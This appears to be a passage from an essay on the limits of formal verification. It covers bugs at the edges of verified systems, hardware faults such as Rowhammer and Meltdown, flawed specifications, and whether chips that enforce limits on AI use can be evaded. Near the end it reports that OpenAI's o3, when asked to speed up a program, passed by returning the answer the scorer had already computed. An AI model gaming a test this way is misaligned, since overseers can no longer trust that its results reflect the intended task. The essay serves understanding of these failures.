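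| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Protocols for keeping copies of data consistent are notoriously difficult, and even mature unverified systems have many bugs in them. The researchers found the bugs in code that was usually only a few hundred lines long, where a proof's assumptions have to match how a real network or disk behaves. For example, one server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. IronFleet, the system with the least unverified code, had no bugs in its shim layer.

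The zero in the table depends partly on how the study counted bugs. One crash occurred inside a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function called itself once for each missing entry in a log, and it ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues assigned this bug to the shim layer because the proof did not cover memory use. They also excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so their study provides no evidence that those are free of bugs.

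These studies found no bugs, or almost none, in the verified code, so none of them gives a ratio of bugs in verified and unverified code. They do suggest that extra effort is best spent where the verified code meets the rest of the system. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at those boundaries, and the tests detected 13 of their 16 bugs.

NASA had met the same problem in 1999 on its Deep Space 1 probe. Two years earlier, researchers had checked part of the probe's autonomous control software with a model checker, a tool that explores every state of a simplified model. They found several errors in how parallel parts of the program coordinated, and the developers corrected them. In flight, the software stopped because a fault in code the researchers had not checked left two parts of the program waiting for each other.

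The fault in flight was almost identical to one that the model checker had found two years earlier in a different part of the program. When Ron Garret, who had worked on the software, described the failure on a mailing list in 2016, another member asked whether he meant that formal methods had failed, since they seemed to have been quite successful. Dillinger (2016), in *Formal Verification*, answered that the specification must have contained a bug. Specifications can contain bugs, but that is the wrong diagnosis here.

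## How can hardware break a proved guarantee?

Even if somebody verified every layer of software in the trusted base, the program would still run on a physical chip. A proof describes the processor as an abstract machine, in which 2 + 3 gives 5 by definition. A real chip gives 5 because certain transistors switch in time and hold the right voltages. No proof about the abstract machine can establish that they will, because that is an empirical matter.

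### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, which people can learn about only through observation, and observation never gives certainty.

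Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters and a few careful replies, which the logician Barwise reviewed in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young answered that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who disagreed would have to give up mathematical physics too. They wanted accurate predictions from verification, not certainty. Dobson and Randell argued that advocates of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program runs correctly with people's reasons for believing that it will. In their view, a proof gives people a reason to believe a program will run correctly, but it rules out only certain errors.

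Barwise observed that both camps accepted, more than they admitted, that mathematical certainty applies to a model of the computer, not the computer itself. They disagreed about how much this matters. Barwise thought it mattered no more than in the rest of applied mathematics, and perhaps less, because people build computers and understand them well. He thought the real mistake was forgetting that the model and the machine are different things, and he called this the Fallacy of Identification.

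In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. Like Dijkstra, he thinks testing can't replace proof either. He compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

Fetzer was right that no proof covers a physical device, but that doesn't justify his pessimism about verification, because a prediction can be very reliable without being certain. Its reliability depends on how often chips behave differently from their models, and on whether anyone is trying to make them do so.

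### The VIPER dispute

While Fetzer and his critics argued, a company was selling a processor called VIPER as proved correct. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, had designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. RSRE kept the design simple so that people could verify it. It described the chip at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, and verification meant proving that each level correctly implements the one above. Promotional material claimed "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification.

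Cohn, who had done the main proofs, objected in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that she had completed only the proof linking the top two levels. In that proof, the same unevaluated expression stands for the arithmetic unit on both sides, so the result would hold even if the unit added wrongly. For the third level, she had derived the effect of each instruction but had not finished comparing those effects with the top level. To her knowledge, nobody had formally proved anything about the gate level, which RSRE had checked by simulation. The top level also omitted what happens when an operator resets the chip or the memory fails to respond, so no proof based on it could cover those events.

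In a review for NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) also found too little evidence for the claim about the gates. They noticed that the specification did not connect VIPER's addition of 32-bit words with ordinary whole-number addition, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adds two signed numbers correctly.

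More proving could have closed all these gaps, but not the other one Cohn described, between any formal description and the chip. Her work uncovered small errors in the descriptions that were not in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. The chips were already in production when she began. With such a loose connection between the descriptions and the chips, the errors could as easily have been in the chips instead.

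In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded Fetzer's point. He wrote that his team had put almost as much effort into guarding against hardware breakdown as into making the design correct.

The dispute had commercial consequences. Windley (1990) repeated a press report that Teknis, an Australian company developing a railway signalling and crossing system with VIPER, was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. In May 1991, the ministry told the British Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in its design, and that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used the chip (Hansard, 1991). Charter Technologies, which sold VIPER under licence, sued the ministry but went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*,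 traced the controversy to a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

### What seL4's proofs assume about hardware

The developers of seL4 avoid VIPER's mistake by publishing their assumptions. Their proofs assume that the hardware matches the formal model, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. They also assume that other devices don't write to memory where they shouldn't. Many disks and network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.

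In *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024), Meier, Liu and colleagues argue that these assumptions don't match modern chips. A chip may contain several additional processors that seL4 doesn't control, each running manufacturer firmware that outsiders can't inspect. The manual for one of their examples has more than 8,000 pages. They propose using such manuals to write a formal description of each chip, with worst-case assumptions, and deriving from it which software can access which memory. Users have to trust any software that can access seL4's memory.

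Four kinds of physical event can break the assumptions even if the manual is accurate about everything it covers.

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory give the results that the model prescribes | Particle strikes and defective cores |
| Memory keeps a value until something writes to that location | Disturbance between neighbouring cells |
| The model includes every way for information to get out | Side channels such as timing and power use |
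| The chip and its connections are as the designer intended | Tampering |

### Particle strikes and defective cores

A chip stores each bit as a small electric charge or a voltage. When a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower hits an atom in the silicon, the collision releases charge. If enough of it collects in the wrong place, a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. The chip is undamaged and works normally afterwards. Such neutrons are a few hundred times more common at an airliner's cruising altitude than at sea level.

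On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need, and about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix before flying again. For most of them, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software in one flight-control computer. The older version presumably coped better with corrupted data.

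The explanation is not certain. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar radiation was unremarkable that day and suggested that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system could have been the cause. A flipped bit usually leaves no trace on the chip, so investigators must infer the cause by ruling out others. Whichever particle was responsible, software whose correctness depends on a stored value has no guarantee once that value changes by itself.

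A defective processor core can give wrong answers for years before anyone notices. In 2021 engineers at Meta described a core that computed 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, though it got many similar calculations right. The error was discovered because a program that used the result as a file size treated some files as empty and lost them. Google reported the same year that it had found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Manufacturing flaws and ageing can both cause these defects, and factory tests miss some of them.

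Training an AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so faults that are rare on any one chip happen regularly. In its 2023 report on its Gemini models, Google said it expected silent data corruption, meaning wrong results without any error signal, to affect training every week or two. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors, and traced six of them to silent data corruption, though this counts only the corruption it detected. In 2025 Jeffrey Ma and colleagues compared training on healthy computers with training on computers that had failed Amazon's production tests. The faults usually changed each training step only slightly, but the models gradually drifted to different weights, and some runs had sudden jumps in error. The computation that produced a model may therefore differ slightly from the one described in a theorem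 about its training program.

### Memory cells that disturb each other

In the main memory of most computers, each bit is stored as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells by reading and rewriting it, typically every 64 milliseconds. In an effect called Rowhammer, accessing one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak faster from neighbouring rows. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips.

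A program can change data in a row of memory it never addressed, using only ordinary reads of memory it is allowed to use. That row may belong to another program or to the operating system. seL4's proof that one program can't alter another's data without permission covers every write the kernel allows, but its model doesn't include the possibility that reading one location changes a value in another.

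In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that repeatedly accessing one row of memory could flip bits in nearby rows in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. Flipping a bit took at least 139,000 accesses. By 2020, 4,800 were enough on the most vulnerable of the newer chips, because smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together. Manufacturers have added defences that refresh rows at risk, but in September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 recent modules they tested from one manufacturer.

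Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar extended the attack to graphics processors in 2025. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, and a single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do so much damage because a common 16-bit number format uses five bits to record a number's size as a power of two. If the highest of those five changes from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. A robustness proof for the original classifier would still be correct, but it would not apply to the altered network in memory.

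The attacker must run a program on the same graphics processor as the classifier. The researchers found no bit flips on the other two graphics processors they tested. On the A6000, turning on error correction stops these single-bit flips, but it slows some AI workloads by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory.

### Leaks through timing

A specification may require that program S get no information about program T's data. Even if the operating system stops S from reading T's memory, two programs on the same processor can share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When T runs, its data pushes some of S's data out of the cache. S's reads of that data then take longer, and timing them can reveal which parts of the cache T used. If the addresses T uses depend on a secret, the timings reveal something about the secret. A model that records the contents of memory but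 not the time each read takes omits this leak, so a proof based on that model cannot rule it out.

Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, made this kind of leak much more serious. Modern processors save time by starting on instructions before determining whether the program should execute them. If it should not, the processor discards the results and leaves every register and memory location as the manual specifies. But whatever the discarded instructions loaded remains in the cache, where its effect on timing can reveal it. Spectre exposes a program's secrets through that program's own discarded instructions. Meltdown uses the attacker's discarded instructions to read the operating system's memory, which is possible because the affected chips, mostly from Intel, did not enforce the access check in time.

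Meltdown changes nothing in memory, so it left seL4's correctness theorem intact. seL4 also has a confidentiality theorem, which establishes that secrets don't leak from one part of the system to another. The theorem assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, which seL4's developers acknowledge is false. It covers leaks through what the kernel stores but not through timing. It also doesn't apply to Intel's chips, which belong to the x86 family. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) lists security proofs for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, but only functional correctness for x86.

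Meltdown did not refute any theorem, but people who ran seL4 on an affected chip could still have their secrets stolen. The assumption was written down, but nobody had known how badly it could fail. In late December 2017, a user of seL4's mailing list asked about a change to Linux that hid more of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. The user could think of little that an attacker might learn from seL4 without such a change. Adrian (2017) replied that seL4 didn't need the protection the change seemed intended to provide, and called the probing of shared hardware a known and "currently unsolvable" problem. A few days later, Meltdown showed that an attacker could read the contents of the kernel's memory as well as guess its layout. seL4's developers then added an option on x86 that leaves only a small part of the kernel within a program's reach.

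### What work on timing channels has proved

seL4's research group had been warning before 2018 that processors don't properly divide their caches between programs, as CSIRO's *Crisis* recalls. The remedy they developed is time protection, in which the operating system keeps one program's activity from affecting how fast another runs. According to Heiser (2018), this removes the channels that Spectre and Meltdown need to get data out.

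*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a method meant to stop one program, S, from learning about another, T, through the processor's caches. The larger caches can be divided, because a memory address determines which part of the cache holds its data. The operating system gives T and S addresses that lead to different parts. The small caches inside a processor core can't be divided this way, so the system clears them whenever it switches from T to S. Clearing takes longer if T has changed a lot of data, and that delay could reveal information about T, so the system then waits until a fixed time has passed. For example, if a switch takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, S always starts after 50. If a rare switch takes 55, S can detect the extra 5 microseconds.

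In tests on x86 and Arm processors, some chips had no instruction for clearing certain parts of a core and no way to turn those parts off. On these chips, no operating system can stop the leak. Sison's group and ETH Zurich therefore worked with an open RISC-V processor that has the missing instructions, including one that clears everything in the core and waits until a set time.

In 2023 Sison and four colleagues published a machine-checked proof that a simplified, generic operating system that divides, clears and waits in this way leaks no information through the timing of the hardware in their model. As of 2026, they are still trying to prove the same of seL4. One step is to show that while the kernel is working for T, it accesses only addresses in T's part of the system, since accessing any others would leave a trace in the wrong part of the cache.

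The proof needs only a contract with the hardware, under which anything that can affect timing can be either divided or cleared. That is much less to ask of a manufacturer than a full description of its caches, and it would also cover undiscovered timing leaks, provided they come from parts that the contract governs. But somebody still has to establish that a given chip meets the contract, and the proof doesn't cover other channels, such as the chip's power use.

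### Tampering with the chip or its wires

Confidential computing lets a customer rent a computer without having to trust its owner. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, so the owner can't read it. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, that it is genuine hardware running the agreed software. AI companies can use this to keep a model's weights secret on rented machines.

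In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the wires between processor and memory. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic on servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. The researchers used these patterns to recover the secret keys that sign attestations. Anyone with these keys can make an insecure machine pass as a secure one, and the researchers showed that this also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

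Nothing malfunctioned in this attack. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist an attacker with physical access to the wires. A proof of the attestation software would also assume that no attacker has this access, but the customer may have bought the service for protection from the hardware's owner, who does have it.

An attacker at the factory could alter the chip. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a random number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. The wiring stays the same, so the altered chip looks like an unaltered one even under an ordinary microscope. The weakened generator also passed its built-in self-test. A proof about the original circuit design would still be correct, but it would not apply to the altered chip.

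### Better models and what they leave out

One reply to these problems is to verify the hardware design as well. Chip makers have done a good deal of this since 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly because a table in its circuits lacked five entries. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Trying to prove that the circuit divides correctly would have revealed the missing entries. Models can also include more of a chip's surroundings than VIPER's did. Brock and Hunt contrast VIPER with the FM8502, a processor whose proof allows for arbitrary delays in the memory's response.

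A proof that a processor gives the right result for every instruction would not have prevented Spectre or Meltdown, because the chips did give the right results. Such a proof also can't detect a manufacturing flaw in one chip, or a core that wears out after three years.

Redundancy deals with such faults. RSRE built a version of VIPER that runs in pairs and stops if the two chips' outputs differ. As with two proof checkers, the second chip helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Two Pentiums with the same division flaw would both have returned the wrong answer, 1.33374. Kershaw's team therefore commissioned a second gate-level design of VIPER in a different technology, in case the design software or the manufacturing process introduced faults below the level of their proofs.

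A common scheme for error-correcting memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It provably repairs any single flipped bit and detects any two, but three or more can go unnoticed. This is usually good enough for particle strikes on separate cells. A Rowhammer attacker, however, can aim for several flips in the same word, and in 2019 Lucian Cojocar and colleagues showed that this could defeat error correction on real servers.

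Cryptographers guard against side channels by proving that a program is constant-time, meaning that neither the instructions it executes nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret. The program's running time then can't reveal the secret, provided that timing depends only on instructions and addresses. Hertzbleed, published in 2022, showed that this assumption can fail. Modern processors slow down when they use too much power, and their power use depends slightly on the data, so a constant-time program can run faster with one secret than with another. Researchers can extend the proof to cover this by adding power and processor speed to the model, but they learned from an experiment that the model needed them.

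Each of these replies makes progress by replacing an assumption with a weaker one. None can establish that the model now includes everything relevant, because that is a claim about the chip and the proof covers only the model. How much the omissions matter depends on whether the threat is random faults or an attacker. Engineers can measure how often particles flip bits and add enough redundancy to reach the error rate they need. No such rate exists for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and attackers look specifically for effects that the model leaves out.

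### Provably compliant AI chips

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that carries out certain actions only after checking a proof that they follow the rules. For example, an AI chip might stop working unless it regularly receives a signed permission, or run only programs that come with a proof of some safety property. Governments could then limit what people do with powerful chips without trusting the chips' owners.

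The checking circuit is a good candidate for verification because it is small and its job is easy to state. Existing methods could prove that it never releases the chip without a valid signature. That proof guarantees that the chip will not run without permission only if the signing key stays secret, the memory keeps the values that record the permission, the factory builds the circuit as designed, and there is no way around the circuit. Attackers have broken the first two conditions on commercial hardware, and Becker's altered transistors show how the third could fail.

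The threat is also worse for AI chips than in most of these cases. A cloud provider usually has a reputation to protect and customers who may leave. An owner who wants to escape the limits on an AI chip has physical access to it, can spend months on it, and can destroy several chips while learning how to open one. Designers of secure hardware often add sensors that erase the keys when somebody opens the case. They can prove that the keys are erased whenever a sensor triggers, but people test whether every way of getting in triggers a sensor by trying to get in.

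Omohundro expects proofs to extend down to the physics of the hardware. In the 2024 LessWrong debate, he suggested that a full solution to Rowhammer would probably need a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetism and materials, from which one could derive every dangerous pattern of use. He also argued that the laws of physics limit what any AI can do, however capable it is. Such a model would be valuable, and the laws of physics are a secure premise, but they determine what a chip does only together with a description of that particular chip. Memory cells from the same production line leak charge at different rates, so the dangerous patterns also vary. Getting the description requires measuring the chip or trusting the factory.

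A chip like this could still be worth building, because it would make evasion slower and more expensive, and inspectors could look for the equipment that evasion requires. Its guarantee would hold against attackers who have only the abilities included in the model. A regulator would need to know what those abilities are, and how much money and time skilled people had spent trying to defeat the chip by other means.

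## How do we know that a specification says what we want?

Even a chip that matched its model perfectly would only carry out what somebody had specified. Whether the specification expresses what people need is a separate question, and software engineers had a standard way of putting it long before anyone proposed verifying AI systems.

### Three statements that have to fit together

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published the formula in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). It connects three statements, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines roughly as follows:

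- The requirement R is what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- The domain knowledge K is what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
- The specification S is what the machine must do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly.

The formula is

K, S ⊢ R

It means that R follows logically from K and S alone. R can concern things the machine never interacts with. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements, not just the most important one.

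Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. Suppose R is that a rising car stops within 0.25 inches of the requested floor. The machine can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so it can't measure the car's exact position. Jackson's domain knowledge includes the facts that the sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Let S be that the machine switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, travels 8 inches further, and stops 0.25 inches below the floor, so R follows.

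This argument can fail in three ways:

- S is too weak. If S only says to switch the motor off at some point while the sensor is on, the machine may wait until the car is 2 inches below the floor. The car then stops 6 inches above it.
- K is false. If a worn brake lets the car travel 10 inches, it stops 1.75 inches too high, although the machine did exactly what S says.
- R is not what people need. In a fire, a lift that takes people promptly to the burning floor satisfies R.

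Formal verification of the lift's software proves that the program meets S. The proof could succeed in all three cases.

### A sorting program that loses the data

A specification for sorting a list might require that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The specification is missing a requirement that the program keep the elements of the original list.

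The obvious repairs are also too weak. If the output must be as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, the program can turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2, since both lists contain only 1 and 2. The specification must require every number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. For whole numbers, this and the ordering rule permit only one output.

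A program that meets this specification may still not do what its user wants. A teacher who sorts a class by name and then by grade may expect pupils with the same grade to stay in alphabetical order, but the specification allows them to be in any order. It also doesn't limit running time, so a program can meet it by trying every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one. With 20 different numbers, that could take 2.4 × 10^18 attempts.

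### The landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes logic more complicated than the explanation people often give, that the aircraft's computer mistook a wet runway for flight.

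The A320 slows down with spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift), reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand after a reverser deployed in flight, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's designers therefore made each device depend on signs that the aircraft was on the ground.

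| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in normal mode | Wheels on both sides turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed |

Suppose the requirement R is that pilots can use reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the runway and never when it is in the air. The specification S is that the system permits reverse thrust exactly when both landing gear struts are compressed. R follows from S only if the domain assumptions K include the claim that both struts are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

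The pilots had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached faster than usual. They also had a tailwind above the permitted limit. To counter a crosswind, they landed on the right wheels first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried most of the weight, about 50 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes by Leyman's estimate in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). Compressing one strut took 6.3 tonnes, and the left strut was not compressed until nine seconds after the right wheels touched down. The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels turned fast enough, but on Leyman's analysis the tyres slid on a film of water and never reached the required speed.

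For those nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway and K was false. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The investigators found no fault in the equipment. They named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that the aircraft's design had limited what the crew could do. During the investigation, The Independent reported that Airbus had denied a design fault was to blame. Leyman calculated that in the actual conditions the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop, measured from the start of the runway. It would have needed 2,745 metres without the braking delay, or 2,700 with less excess speed. If the tyres had not slid on the water, the wheels would have triggered the braking in time, and the aircraft would have stopped in about 2,350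 metres. Any one of these changes would have kept it on the runway, so Leyman saw no point in singling out one cause.

He also found that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, only three knots more than Lufthansa's manual allowed. This aircraft was 29 knots too fast as it came in over the runway. The designers' assumption about the struts was true in ordinary landings, but domain knowledge often holds only within a range like this, which the formula doesn't show unless somebody writes it into K.

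### A secure handshake and an insecure network

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range read traffic on these networks without violating either of the proved properties.

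The device answers the third message with the fourth and then starts using the key. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so if the router doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message. When the third arrives again, a vulnerable device reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter.

The counter matters because the device encrypts each packet with a string of bits that it computes from the key and the counter. Each bit of the encrypted packet is 1 if the corresponding bits of the packet and the string differ, and 0 if they match. Suppose the string is 1011 and the packet is 0110, so the device sends 1101. After the reset it produces the same string, so it encrypts the packet 1100 as 0111. An attacker can often guess the first packet, because many packets have standard contents. Comparing 0110 with 1101 then gives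 the attacker the string 1011, and comparing that string with 0111 gives the second packet, 1100, without the key.

The requirement in the proof was that nobody else learns the key, but users needed nobody else to read their traffic. A secret key protects the traffic only if the device never uses it twice with the same counter value. Neither the proof's specification nor its model, which didn't describe when a device installs a key, included this condition. The failure could be classified as a gap in the model or as a specification that was too weak for the users' requirement.

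The repaired protocol installs each key only once. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a machine-checked analysis of it, using a model that included key installation and the counters. Formal methods could therefore have found the attack, but the three researchers knew what to include in the model because Vanhoef and Piessens had already discovered it.

### Why no proof can compare a formula with a wish

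In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith explained that a proof of a program's correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. He thought "relative consistency" would be a better name than "correctness".

Suppose somebody wants to prove that a specification S captures a wish W. A proof can only use formal statements, so she first has to write W as a formula W′. She can then prove that S entails W′, but she still has to ask whether W′ captures W, which is the problem she started with. However many formulas she adds, someone eventually has to judge whether a formula matches something in her head or in the world. Checking proof checkers with other proof checkers likewise ends with something people have to trust without proof.

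Smith's example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. A proof that the software met the designers' specification would not have prevented the alarm.

The size of the gap depends on the words involved. Jackson points out that nobody disagrees about whether a key on a keyboard was pressed, because engineers built the circuit to settle that question. Words for the rest of the world are vaguer. An airline's software deals with flights, but it may be unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one flight at the same time. Jackson advises picking a few terms that people can apply reliably, writing down a rule for recognising each, and defining all the others from them. For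 example, "x is the mother of y" leaves open whether stepmothers count, while "x is the genetic mother of y" settles it. Such rules are never perfect, and a conclusion about the world can be no more accurate than the rules behind it, but they only have to be good enough for their purpose. For example, "bird" needs further explanation in software for the study of evolution but not in software for a children's zoo.

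During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light was showing whether the valve's electromagnet had current. In Jackson's view, the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "shut" meant.

Smith's argument shows that a specification can't be proved right, but everyone can still be justifiably confident in it. Few people doubt, for example, that the three-part specification of the maximum function matches what they mean. As with Fetzer's argument about hardware, the practical question is how often the part we can't prove causes problems.

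### How often requirements cause failures

The figures people quote most often come from two 1990s studies. Robyn Lutz (1993) analysed 387 software errors that NASA's testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Among the errors that could have endangered a spacecraft and where the software's function was wrong, 62% on Voyager and 79% on Galileo arose because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. John Rushby, summarising this work the same year, reported that only 3 of 197 critical faults were coding errors.

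These numbers overstate the share of requirements errors in software generally. The errors Lutz studied were found in integration and system testing, when engineers put the parts together, after programmers had tested each part separately and removed many of their own coding mistakes. This sample may still be more useful for verification, because a proof also removes coding mistakes and leaves other errors in place.

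The UK's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems in *Out of Control* (1995). It traced 44% of them mainly to the specification, 21% to changes made after the system was in service, 15% to design, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 6% to installation. Most of these specification faults concerned how reliable a safety function had to be (about 32% of all incidents) rather than what the function should do (12%). The sample is small and not random, and it covers electrical and mechanical controls as well as software.

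Neither study examined formally verified systems. The closest evidence comes from Fonseca and colleagues, who attributed two of the 16 bugs in their study to specifications. None of these samples supports a general percentage, but they all indicate that wrong requirements are a common source of serious failures in carefully engineered systems.

### Customers who have no specification

Galois, a company that verifies software, often finds that its clients have no written requirements it can use. According to its *Specifications Don't Exist*, a client asked for the specification of a giant system may produce two slides, or 7,000 pages of prose. When the verifiers report that the system does something the document rules out, the client may answer that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. Writing a specification together is also hard, because clients who are asked whether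 the system should allow some behaviour often reply that they have never thought about that situation.

Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF for the American defence research agency DARPA. The finished specification neither matches what real PDF readers do nor states what everyone agrees they should do, even though PDF seemed a favourable case, with a maintained written standard and many working readers. Users blame the reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty documents, and each does so a little differently. In a large collection, the researchers could not say whether most documents were good or bad.

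The best-known successes of formal verification are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels. These systems have clear boundaries, and their designers and users agree on what they should do. Galois concludes that such systems are a small and unrepresentative group, and that most others cannot have a precise and coherent specification.

That conclusion is too strong if it covers every kind of specification. Galois itself mentions the Rust programming language, whose compiler guarantees that programs written in its safe part have no memory errors. The same guarantee would be valuable for a PDF reader even if nobody could say what a PDF is. But Galois's experience does show that people often can't specify everything they want from a system, and may not have decided what they want.

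### "Harm" has no agreed definition

People who want to verify AI systems often have very broad requirements, such as that a system does no harm. Young (2025) observes in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia of effort. A surgeon's cut may or may not be harmful, depending on whether the patient agreed to it, what the alternatives were, and how it turned out.

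Young also offers a mathematical argument that any specification of such a concept must be incomplete. Let O be whether something is really harmful, and let I be what the specification says about it. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is beforehand. The mutual information between O and I measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that whenever H(O) is above zero, the specification removes less than all of it:

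I(O; I) < H(O)

A simple case shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose half of all payment requests carry a valid signature, and let O be whether a given request has one. Then H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that checks the signature always agrees with O, so it removes the full bit of uncertainty, and the two sides are equal. Young derives the claim from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. The theorem gives only "less than or equal to". To get "less than", one has to assume that the specification lacks some information about O, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

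The claim is true if we read O as the verdict of one person chosen at random, and if people would still disagree about what counts as harm after learning all the facts. Neither a specification nor a thoughtful person could then predict O perfectly. The inequality would describe disagreement among people, which Young proposes to measure by asking many of them to judge the same difficult cases.

Young's suggested alignment score, the mutual information divided by H(O), would be a poor measure of safety. A specification that labels every harmful act safe and every safe act harmful gets a perfect score of 1, because reversing its answers gives the correct ones. A specification that forbids all harmful acts and a few harmless ones scores below 1, although it errs only on the side of caution and never permits harm.

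So Young's mathematics adds little to the observation that nobody has a definition of harm. That alone rules out a proof of harmlessness for now.

### What optimisers do with an omission

A human programmer who receives the faulty sorting specification will almost certainly write a program that keeps the elements, because she knows what sorting is for. An automated search lacks this knowledge unless somebody supplies it. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues describe how GenProg, a tool that tries out many small changes to code, was used to repair a faulty sorting program. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's repair passed by making the program return an empty list.

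Training that rewards language models for passing tests can teach them to pass without doing the intended task, even when they can describe that task correctly. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already computed and returned that answer, which took almost no time.

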